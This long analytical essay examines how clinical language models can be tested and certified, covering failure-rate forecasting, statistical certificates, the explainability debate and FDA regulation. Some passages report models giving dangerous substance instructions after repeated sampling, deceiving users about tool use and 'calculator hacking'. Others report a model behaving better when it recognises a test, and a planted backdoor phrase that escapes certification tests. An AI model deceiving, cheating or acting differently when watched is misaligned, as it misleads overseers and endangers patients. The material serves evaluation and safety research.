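where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest questions in the test. In an invented example, the evaluators test 1,000 questions and extend the curve to larger numbers.

| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one | Source |
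|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests asking Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

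This improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a hospital, and the researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The method assumes that questions after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the curve keeps its shape. Evaluators must also know which bad answer to look for, such as "daily" where methotrexate requires "weekly", because they can't calculate the probability of an error nobody has thought of.

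In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They start from random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations whose results are at least as severe, and repeat. Suppose each of three stages keeps the worst tenth and 30 per cent of the last set counts as a failure. The failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations.

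Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, a failure that can worsen by degrees. A change from "weekly" to "daily" has no such degrees, so the search would have no gradual increase to follow. They also generated their prompts as token sequences from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in actual use.

### Statistical certificates

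Some researchers use the word "certificate" for a mathematical statement about a language model's behaviour, unrelated to a regulator's approval. Such a certificate might give 95 per cent confidence that a model answers safely at least 99 per cent of the time when the questions come from a precisely defined source.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such sources. The programmer starts with a graph, a set of items such as drugs and diseases with links between related ones. The program picks random parts of the graph, inserts them into sentence templates, sends the resulting questions to the model and counts the acceptable answers. It can then calculate the certificate with the Clopper-Pearson method, an exact procedure that the rule of three approximates when there are no failures.

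A certificate of this kind therefore needs as many cases as any other test, but the cases take almost no effort to produce. Chaudhary and colleagues highlight certificates of failure. For example, they found with 95 per cent confidence that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information when prompts try to extract it. A small sample is enough to detect failures this common, but certifying that failures are rare would still take tens of thousands of questions.

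The certificate also depends on the described source of questions matching real use. A hospital could use a program to combine ages, doses, creatinine values and other medicines into millions of questions about methotrexate. These would all follow the programmer's templates, so the certificate would not cover a question from a man who takes methotrexate and asks only which mouthwash to buy for his sore mouth.

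Another kind of certificate allows a model to decide only the cases where it is likely to be reliable. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) use a compressed model and pass uncertain cases to the larger, uncompressed version. Compression stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory a 70-billion-parameter model needs from over 140 gigabytes to little more than 40.

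The models had to accept or reject pieces of information that supposedly came from a patient's case summary. For each decision, the program takes the difference between the compressed model's scores for "accept" and "reject". If the difference is above a threshold, the compressed model's decision stands; otherwise, the full model decides. Lazem and Teahan used 1,250 decisions to find the lowest threshold at which they could be 90 per cent confident that the two versions disagree in at most 5 per cent of the cases left to the compressed one. They then checked the result on 1,250 decisions about other patients.

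On average, the certificate held for all eleven models Lazem and Teahan tested. But when OpenBioLLM-70B rejected something, its full version disagreed 17.4 per cent of the time. These rejections were too rare to affect the average much. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections. The full versions then had to make between 1 and 20 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model.

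OpenBioLLM-70B and one other model had too few rejections to certify any, so the full version took them all. The method tries 50 thresholds for each kind of decision and has to allow for some of them passing by luck. Its formula therefore requires at least 135 decisions of a kind, even with perfect agreement, whereas a single test at 95 per cent confidence would need 59.

The certificate limits disagreement with the full model, so it does not rule out errors that both versions make. A hospital could pass the uncertain cases to a doctor and certify agreement with doctors instead, but doctors would first have to decide all the cases used to set the thresholds. The guarantee also applies only if later patients come from the same population as the earlier ones.

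### When the patients or the answers change

Lazem and Teahan tested what happens if that last assumption fails. They varied the proportion of cases that called for acceptance or rejection. Disagreement could exceed the promised limit when they used one threshold for both, but stayed within it when they used separate thresholds.

The difference arises because the overall disagreement rate depends on how many of the decisions are rejections. If a model disagrees with its full version on 17.4 per cent of rejections and, say, 1 per cent of acceptances, the overall rate is 2.6 per cent when a tenth of its decisions are rejections and 9.2 per cent when half are, although the model has not changed. Separate thresholds for rejections and acceptances guard against this shift. They don't help if both kinds of decision become harder, as they might at a hospital that treats rarer diseases.

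A model can also give the same patient different answers. Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku many questions about dangerous substances, repeating each at least 100 times. Some questions that it usually refused still occasionally drew usable instructions. Many questions had less than a 1 in 100 chance of producing the unwanted answer, so the model will nearly always pass a test that asks such a question only once.

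The rule of three still applies if the test uses the same sampling settings as the hospital. Asking each of 30,000 independent questions once then gives a correct bound on the average failure rate. But asking 3,000 questions ten times each is not a substitute for asking 30,000 independent ones.

### When the supplier replaces the model

A bound applies only to the version tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as producing disallowed content or deceiving users about tool use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

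Rates also changed under the same model name, often by more than they did between versions. Williams and colleagues can't attribute this to a single cause, partly because OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions in the meantime. A hospital that uses a model over the internet might not notice such an update.

They also tried to forecast the new model's rates of misbehaviour before release. They took real conversations with the older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

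The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as which tools were available to the model, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

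A hospital could use the same idea when its supplier announces a new version. It could run its 30,000 test cases again overnight and have doctors read only the answers that differ in substance from the approved ones. If 2 per cent differ, the doctors would have 600 answers to read, which is 20 hours of work. But the test cases must still resemble those of current patients, and the supplier must not have trained the new version on the test cases.

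### When the model recognises a test

Experiments with the Jacobian lens suggested that a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. If so, a test with no failures gives too low a bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model recognises 27,000 of 30,000 test cases and is careful only in those. The other 3,000 support a bound of 1 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that all 30,000 would have supported.

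Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's models identified conventional safety evaluations as tests far more often than the replayed conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that in real use, where a model may also misidentify a conversation as a test. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, though the study covered general ChatGPT traffic and not clinical work.

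How much it matters whether a model can distinguish a test from real use depends on why the model fails. If it has not learned that failing kidneys make methotrexate more dangerous, it will get the dose wrong in either setting. The distinction matters more for behaviour that the model can adjust, such as reporting that it has not checked a patient's laboratory results. To test such behaviour, the hospital should use real messages from its own staff.

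## Whether a clinical model must be understood before it is certified

Suppose the pharmacists' model flags all 3,000 dangerous methotrexate prescriptions in a test. That would be good evidence that it misses fewer than the pharmacists do. But nobody can explain how the model recognises a dangerous dose. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether the hospital needs an explanation before it lets the model check real prescriptions.

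### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that good results can be enough, even without an understanding of what produces them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that they were wrong.

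London concludes that where medical knowledge is incomplete, testing whether something works matters more than explaining how. In a passage that *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes, he warns that when people put explanation first, "patients suffer, resources are wasted". He would restrict even an accurate model to the tasks on which evaluators have tested it, and compare it with usual care in trials before doctors rely on it.

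Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy, and medical staff are justified in believing its result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that the process is reliable can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on doubtful assumptions, the program's past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

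They also doubt that explanations solve the problem. If a second program explains the first one's results, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque.

Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable program calculates that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection, two doctors can both accept the result and still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other may hold off until symptoms appear, to spare the baby the side effects.

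*From understanding to justifying*, a later restatement of the theory, states explicitly that a reliable algorithm may make occasional errors. This allowance is a weakness if the errors fall mostly on one group, such as patients with kidney failure. A defender of the theory can demand reliability within each group, but the hospital then needs thousands of test cases per group.

### Models that people can read

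In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that important decisions call for models simple enough for people to follow, which would avoid having to certify a model that nobody understands. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

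Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin distrusts separate explanation programs as much as Durán and Jongsma do. A program that matches the original model in 90 per cent of cases explains the other 10 per cent wrongly, and one that always matched it would make the original model unnecessary. But the objection that an explanation needs its own explanation doesn't affect her proposal, because a person can read a model made of three rules without a second program.

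Rudin's critics object that simple models are too limited. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that they cannot adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes. *No silver bullet* also objects that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model. Rudin accepts that no single definition suits every field.

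Her evidence comes mainly from data in tables with meaningful columns, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She allows that some important decisions might require a black box, though she had not encountered one. Conversation with patients is a good candidate, because it's hard to imagine a short list of rules that would recognise possible methotrexate poisoning in a man's question about mouthwash.

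Checking a prescription is different, because the dose, frequency and creatinine value fit in a table. For their work on New York's electricity grid, Rudin's team built meaningful features partly from free-text repair records. The most accurate models they found were simple ones that used such features. A hospital could similarly have a language model extract the three values from a note and let a readable rule decide whether to raise an alarm. The extraction would still be opaque, but a pharmacist could check the three values against the note in seconds.

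### Explanations of single answers

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) agree with London about what to require, but for a different reason. They reviewed techniques for explaining a model's outputs and described failures that could mislead people making decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

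Rudin gives an example of such a failure. A common technique highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted areas looked essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the highlighting for the correct label might think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

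Ghassemi and colleagues object that there are no suitable methods for explaining a model, so a method that worked would answer their objection. London's argument would still stand, because he thinks a well-tested model can be acceptable without any explanation.

Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, argue that medical evaluations pay too much attention to whether a model reaches the right conclusion and too little to how it got there. Suppose one model advises stopping methotrexate because the patient's kidneys are failing, and another advises it whenever a note mentions the drug and any abnormal blood result. Both would get full marks on a test in which every abnormal result was a kidney result. Sim and Chen want clinicians to see the reasoning so that they can resolve disagreements with the model and find faulty logic.

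Their example of a gap in the evidence is fair, since exam scores don't distinguish these two models. But several methods they review have the model write out its steps, which may not be the steps that produced its answer. A tester could distinguish the two models more directly by adding notes with an abnormal result unrelated to the kidneys.

### How far a model resembles a drug

The comparison with aspirin supports London only if testing a model gives the same kind of assurance as testing a drug. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A supplier can also replace a language model overnight without changing its name. If its contract allows, a hospital can prevent this by keeping a fixed copy of the weights, instructions and sampling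 settings.

A fixed model can become unreliable when its surroundings change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly treats a postcode near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may overestimate the severity of cancers there and lead to unnecessary surgery. Drugs can have a similar problem, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

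Drug doses are easier to test than a language model's inputs. The effects of most drugs change gradually with the dose, so a trial of 10 mg and 20 mg usually gives doctors some idea of what 15 mg will do. Text has no comparable scale, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that a more colourful description of the same symptoms can change a model's advice. A hospital can still estimate the average failure rate from a random sample of real messages, but it has less reason to assume that the model will answer an untested message as it answered similar ones.

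A regulator also approves a drug for particular illnesses, whereas a chat window accepts any question. Restricting models to tested tasks, as London proposes, would remove much of this difference. For example, the hospital could build software that accepts only methotrexate prescriptions and returns only "pass" or "refer to a pharmacist". A general medical chatbot would be more like a drug offered for every illness.

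Lithium is also an imperfect comparison, because doctors know that, like methotrexate, it puts patients with failing kidneys at risk, and they measure its level in the blood. The nearest equivalent for a language model is monitoring its answers, which usually reveals a problem only after the model has given a wrong answer.

Anyone who relies on the comparison with drugs should also accept the standard of evidence required of drugs, which a high score on written cases would not meet. Véliz and colleagues note that unnecessary treatment is hard to recognise in individual patients, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal whether an algorithm is causing it.

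### How far a model resembles a doctor

Patients don't understand how doctors reason either. In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of attitudes to AI in diagnosing rare diseases, one interviewee said that many clinical experts are black boxes too, and that trainees can hardly explain how they arrive at a list of possible diagnoses. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they can predict and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

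However, a hospital can learn more about a doctor than about a model from a medical exam. Anyone who passes it has also spent years with patients under supervision, and a person who can diagnose a heart attack will almost certainly know that it is an emergency, so examiners don't have to test that separately. They do have to test it in language models, because in Bean and colleagues' study the model that was best at naming conditions was the worst at judging how urgently patients needed care.

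A doctor can also lose her licence for her mistakes, which gives her a reason to be careful. Penalties can't give a model such a reason, although they can give one to the supplier or the hospital. Proposals to give models something like a medical licence therefore have to make some person or company answerable.

The pattern of errors matters as well. Suppose there are 100 equally common drug interactions, and each of 100 doctors overlooks a different one. A patient with one of these interactions has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the doctor who overlooks it, and a second doctor would catch the error. Now suppose all 100 doctors rely on copies of one model that overlooks a single interaction. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent, but every patient with that interaction gets the wrong advice, and another copy would not catch the error.

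Doctors can share errors too, as the history of breast surgery shows. Evaluators can also test a model far more thoroughly than they could ever test a doctor, by giving it the same case a thousand times with one detail changed. The comparison with doctors therefore weakens the demand for a complete explanation, but it supports testing models more than doctors are tested.

### Two models with identical test results

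*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) claims that some faults escape every test of this sort. It proves that a sound model and a faulty one can give identical results on all the certification cases and still differ by a chosen amount once in use.

The construction is simple. Suppose a model calculates a danger score for each prescription, and somebody makes a copy with one extra input, *v*, which is 1 if the note contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise:

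score of the copy = score of the original + *W* × *v*.

If the phrase appears in none of the certification cases, *v* is always 0 and the two scores are equal. Any statistic that depends only on the cases, the correct answers and the models' outputs, including accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence, is therefore the same for both models. If *W* is a large negative number, the copy will pass dangerous prescriptions when the phrase occurs in practice, but someone who could read the copy's weights would see *W*.

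Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on an artificial problem. The sound model and the faulty one had identical certification results, but their accuracy in use was 82 per cent and 41 per cent respectively. They also show that if *v* varies slightly in the certification cases, the results differ only slightly.

The two meningitis neurons are another such pair if no patient in the records has only one of the signs. A test note containing the phrase would expose the faulty copy, just as one such patient would distinguish the neurons. The theorem concerns only certification on a given set of cases, so it doesn't rule out finding the fault by testing unusual ones. Shakhovska and colleagues also say they prove only that such pairs exist, not that models in use typically contain such a fault.

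Their language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that they fine-tuned to predict which Telegram messages about a war would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages from one class. They then measured coverage, which is how often the right answer is among those that the model's probabilities don't rule out. The planting had almost no effect on coverage for clean test messages, which stayed between 88 and 90 per cent. But after they planted the phrase in a fifth of the first class's training messages, the model misclassified 99 per cent of messages from the other class when the phrase was added to them, compared with 39 per cent without any planting.

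The check on the model's explanations also missed the fault. Shakhovska and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to the model's decisions, but only on clean messages without the planted phrase. They acknowledge this limitation and did not audit messages that contained the phrase. They also used only one training run for each amount of planted text. The explanations varied so much between runs that their instability was at or above the limit for a pass at every training set size.

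A simpler model based on short sequences of letters gave a more encouraging result. As the researchers planted more messages, its explanations drifted further from the original ones, and the drift tracked the success of the attack. But the drift reached only 0.18, so the corrupted model would still have been certified under the 0.20 limit that the researchers use elsewhere for a pass.

The theorem therefore shows that testing a model on the expected cases can't rule out a hidden fault, and the experiment doesn't provide a working method for ruling one out in a language model. For closed models, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits by the supplier, access for outside evaluators, or depositing the weights with a third party. These measures would give auditors something to inspect, but auditors would still lack a reliable method for inspecting it.

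### Four uses of understanding

People want to understand a clinical model in order to approve it, find the cause of a failure, inform a clinician or assign responsibility. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

London's argument works well for approving a model when the task is narrow, the hospital can sample real cases and an occasional error is tolerable. It works less well when the records are misleading. Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia accurately but rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A test on the same records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that relied on it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered people with asthma.

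London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that nobody had validated the network for deciding who should receive it. He is right, and a trial of that decision might have revealed the danger. But someone who could read the model would have noticed the danger before any patient entered a trial. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, because the hospital gains this check and loses little accuracy.

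Understanding a model helps most when investigators are looking for the cause of a failure. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It performed very well at first but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The network had learned to recognise the X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. Testing at other sites, as Ghassemi and colleagues would recommend, revealed the failure. Once people knew the cause, they could tell what to change and which other hospitals might have the same problem. Even a guess at the cause can be useful, because investigators can test it before acting on it.

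A clinician treating a patient has less time for guesses. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, warn of "ersatz understanding", the false impression that an after-the-fact explanation has made a black box clear. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how clinicians interpret them and how the software presents them. The objections of Ghassemi and colleagues apply most strongly to explanations used during patient care.

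The clinician does need medical information that she can check. If the model's warning cites a creatinine of 210, she can look at the laboratory result, whether or not that number caused the warning. She also needs to know which information the model received. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this, so they can't tell whether to allow for it themselves. Similarly, a doctor who knows her patient stopped another drug yesterday can't tell whether to allow for that if she can't see the medication list the model used.

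Some recommendations also contain hidden value judgements. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy without showing how it weighs a longer life against pain. Durán and Jongsma would have the program list several treatments with their risks, so that doctor and patient can choose. This helps, but how the program ranks the treatments may still reflect the same hidden judgement.

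The same two authors argue that doctors can be responsible for using a model they don't understand, just as they are for using an MRI scanner. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* objects that people need the reasons behind a decision to question and challenge it. Both points hold because they concern different questions. A hospital can decide in advance who answers for the model's errors without knowing how it works. But if a patient dies after taking methotrexate daily, the family will want to know whether the supplier's training, the hospital's instructions or the doctor's reading of the model's answer was at fault.

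Much of this can come from good records. If the hospital has kept the exact model version, the input and the settings, investigators can run the model again with different instructions and see how often it writes "daily". They may then be able to assign responsibility without explaining the model's weights.

### Findings that would change the argument

London's position would be harder to defend if auditors repeatedly found dangerous faults by inspecting models that had already passed large trials on real patients. The auditors would have to identify the faults before anyone knew of the harm, since an explanation is easy to produce afterwards. Durán and Jongsma's position would face a serious problem if their signs of reliability often failed to predict how a program performs at another hospital.

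Rudin has more or less said that an important decision requiring a black box would count against her view. A trial would be convincing if patients did clearly better with a language model than with the best readable system an equally well-funded team could build. Sim and Chen would have to reconsider if models with better reasoning, as judged by the methods they favour, made as many dangerous errors on new cases as equally accurate models with worse reasoning.

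A single experiment could test both Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts and Shakhovska and colleagues' hopes. One team would plant faults in several clinical language models and leave others sound. A second team would then try to identify the faulty models from their weights, without knowing what to look for. If the second team succeeded and rarely flagged a sound model, a certifier would have good reason to require such an inspection. If it did no better than a team that could only ask the models questions, requiring the inspection would add cost and false assurance.

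## How regulators assess clinical language models

A company that sells the pharmacists' model as a medical product has to satisfy a regulator as well as the hospital. The regulator assesses the whole product for a stated medical use, including the model's instructions and the surrounding software, rather than the language model alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in a 2026 discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". GenAI, or generative AI, refers to models that produce text, images or other content. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' submissions to the FDA, quotes the remark in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

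The legal name of a favourable decision differs by country. In the United States, most devices receive "clearance" and the riskiest receive "approval". In the European Union, the manufacturer obtains a certificate and then puts a CE mark on the product.

### From intended use to controlled change

Medical device law requires roughly the same steps in most countries. The manufacturer states the intended use, for example that hospital pharmacists will use a program to find dangerous methotrexate prescriptions for adults. The manufacturer then lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each failure would be, and adds safeguards. It collects evidence that the program works for the stated use. After release, it assesses every change and asks the regulator before making any that could significantly affect safety.

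These steps suit a program that applies a fixed rule to a dose, a frequency and a creatinine value, but each is harder to carry out for a general-purpose language model.

| Step | Program with a fixed rule | Program built on a general language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | It accepts three values and can do nothing else | Users can ask about any drug unless the software stops them |
| Risk analysis | Engineers can list the ways the rule could fail | The model can make errors that nobody listed |
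| Evidence | Tests can cover every branch of the rule | Tests cover a sample of possible messages |
| Controlled change | Only the manufacturer changes the rule | The model's supplier may change the model |

According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that many products rely on another company's model, and that the manufacturer may know little about that model's training data or architecture. This makes it hard to trace an error to its source. If the methotrexate program fails to flag a daily dose, the manufacturer may not know whether its own instructions or the supplier's weights caused the error, and so which safeguard to add.

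Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The American Hospital Association puts the share above 96 per cent, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The association complains that the process limits how many uses a manufacturer can seek permission for at once. This limit is awkward for a company whose model can attempt almost any medical task, but it also forces the company to produce evidence for each use.

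### When general advice becomes a device function

In American law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company that offers a chatbot for general conversation and makes no medical claims can therefore stay outside device regulation, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

In *Unregulated large language models produce clinical decision support output*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) told two general models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, to give only the kind of support that the FDA doesn't treat as a device function, and then presented clinical scenarios. Both models still gave device-like advice. The study didn't measure whether the advice helped patients, but it shows that a manufacturer can't confine a product to its intended use just by writing the limits into the model's instructions.

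A product can gradually move beyond its intended use during a conversation. The conversation may begin with general information about joint pain and end with advice to skip a dose. An evaluator who asked only the opening question would class it as general information. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA is considering how to assess the risk of such products over realistic conversations instead of single answers.

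Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation. Broadly, it must not analyse images or signals, and its users must be health professionals who can review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA issued final guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the guidance covers both software outside the legal definition of a device and cases in which the agency may choose not to enforce its requirements. The same article warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status even if the technology stays the same.

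A methotrexate program that shows the pharmacist the dose, the creatinine value and the relevant sentence of a guideline has a better case for exemption than one that shows only the word "unsafe". The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a program that gives the same warning directly to patients doesn't qualify.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how its rules should apply to generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor a rule. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is not proposing any change of policy or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it already has the legal powers to do what the paper discusses. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the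 approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

The paper still indicates what the FDA may do. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre that wrote the paper, told the news outlet STAT that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. He expects broad guidance on generative AI and narrower documents on particular problems.

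The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on two axes, one for how independently it acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a heart disease risk score. More independent functions direct someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care. Functions that act under a clinician's supervision are more independent still, and those that act alone are the most independent.

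In the paper's examples, as reported by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software takes no action itself. Among software that does act by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

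An output's substance determines its place on the axes, so an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. The FDA is also considering whether to rank functions for patients higher, because patients may be unable to recognise a mistake. The amount of evidence the FDA expects would depend on a product's place on the axes, not on whether it uses a language model.

### Testing a product as medicine tests its trainees

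The FDA is considering assessing generative devices much as medical schools assess students, because nobody can test every message a patient might write. Medical schools examine a student's knowledge and reasoning, watch her with patients and keep assessing her as she gains independence, without testing her on every case she may meet. The FDA's process would start with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests without patients, and go on to "clinical confirmation" under more realistic conditions.

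The manufacturer would test the product as users will receive it, not just the underlying model. This is sensible because, in the NOHARM results, the same instruction to be thorough raised some systems' scores and lowered others'. The FDA lists ten abilities, and the manufacturer would choose those that matter for its product.

| Ability | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow escalation, false reassurance, and sending too few or too many people for urgent care |
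| Staying within scope | Drift over a long conversation, resistance to manipulation, and needless refusals |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Use of current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions and conclusions reached too early |
| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, wrong units and implausible values |
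| Communication | Language that patients misunderstand or that pressures them |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated, reworded or reordered messages |
| Performance in subgroups | Differences by dialect, accent, literacy or other characteristics |
| Acting with tools | Failure to notice a tool's error or to ask a person before an irreversible step |

The list covers many of the failures described in earlier sections, such as giving advice that changes with a patient's wording, or identifying illnesses well but misjudging their urgency. It could still omit an ability that examiners take for granted in doctors.

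Manufacturers would have to fix their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested. The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let its reviewers compare products. It recognises that with public benchmarks, a model may have seen the questions in training, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real patients.

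The FDA describes five kinds of study for clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The methotrexate program could go through them as follows.

| Kind of study | What it would involve for the methotrexate program |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the program on past prescriptions |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on today's prescriptions, but hide its warnings from staff |
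| Standardised interactions | Have trained actors play the people who use it |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its warnings on real cases |
| Prospective study | Let pharmacists use it and record what happens, perhaps in a randomised trial |

Not every product would need a prospective study, which makes sense for low-risk functions. But the first two kinds of study can't show how people respond to a warning, because nobody in them sees it. In Bean and colleagues' study, neither the models' scores when tested alone nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do, so a product for the public needs a study with members of the public.

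Where several answers could be acceptable, the manufacturer might compare the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. About half of clinicians do better than the median one, so a patient who would otherwise have seen a good specialist could receive worse advice from a product that passed the comparison with a median clinician.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

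Most contentiously, the FDA suggests in the paper that it might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

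Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a pre-release study describes one version of a model in one population, and that monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. It adds that a long study can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Innolitics gets its income from such companies, but its point about versions is sound. Through its own monitoring, OpenAI found that rates of several kinds of misbehaviour changed even when the model name stayed the same.

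But monitoring finds a dangerous fault only after patients have received the bad advice, and finding it can take a long time. If a product gives dangerous advice to one in 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly users, about ten people a month receive it. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations each month would see none of these cases in about four months out of five. Complaints and hospital records might reveal the fault sooner, but a patient who wrongly stays at home may never learn that the advice was bad.

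The exchange is therefore easier to justify for frequent, visible and reversible errors, such as badly worded summaries that a doctor corrects before signing, than for rare errors that can kill. The FDA could apply it according to a product's place on the two axes, and the agency describes the monitoring it has in mind as proportionate to risk.

### Information from the model's supplier

A manufacturer that rents a model can't submit facts the supplier won't reveal. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file. The supplier would send the FDA confidential information about the model, and manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission, without necessarily seeing its contents.

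According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups, safeguards and a commitment to announce updates. A supplier that filed only the architecture would omit most of what distinguishes its model from others of the same design. As Mondaq explains, the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product works.

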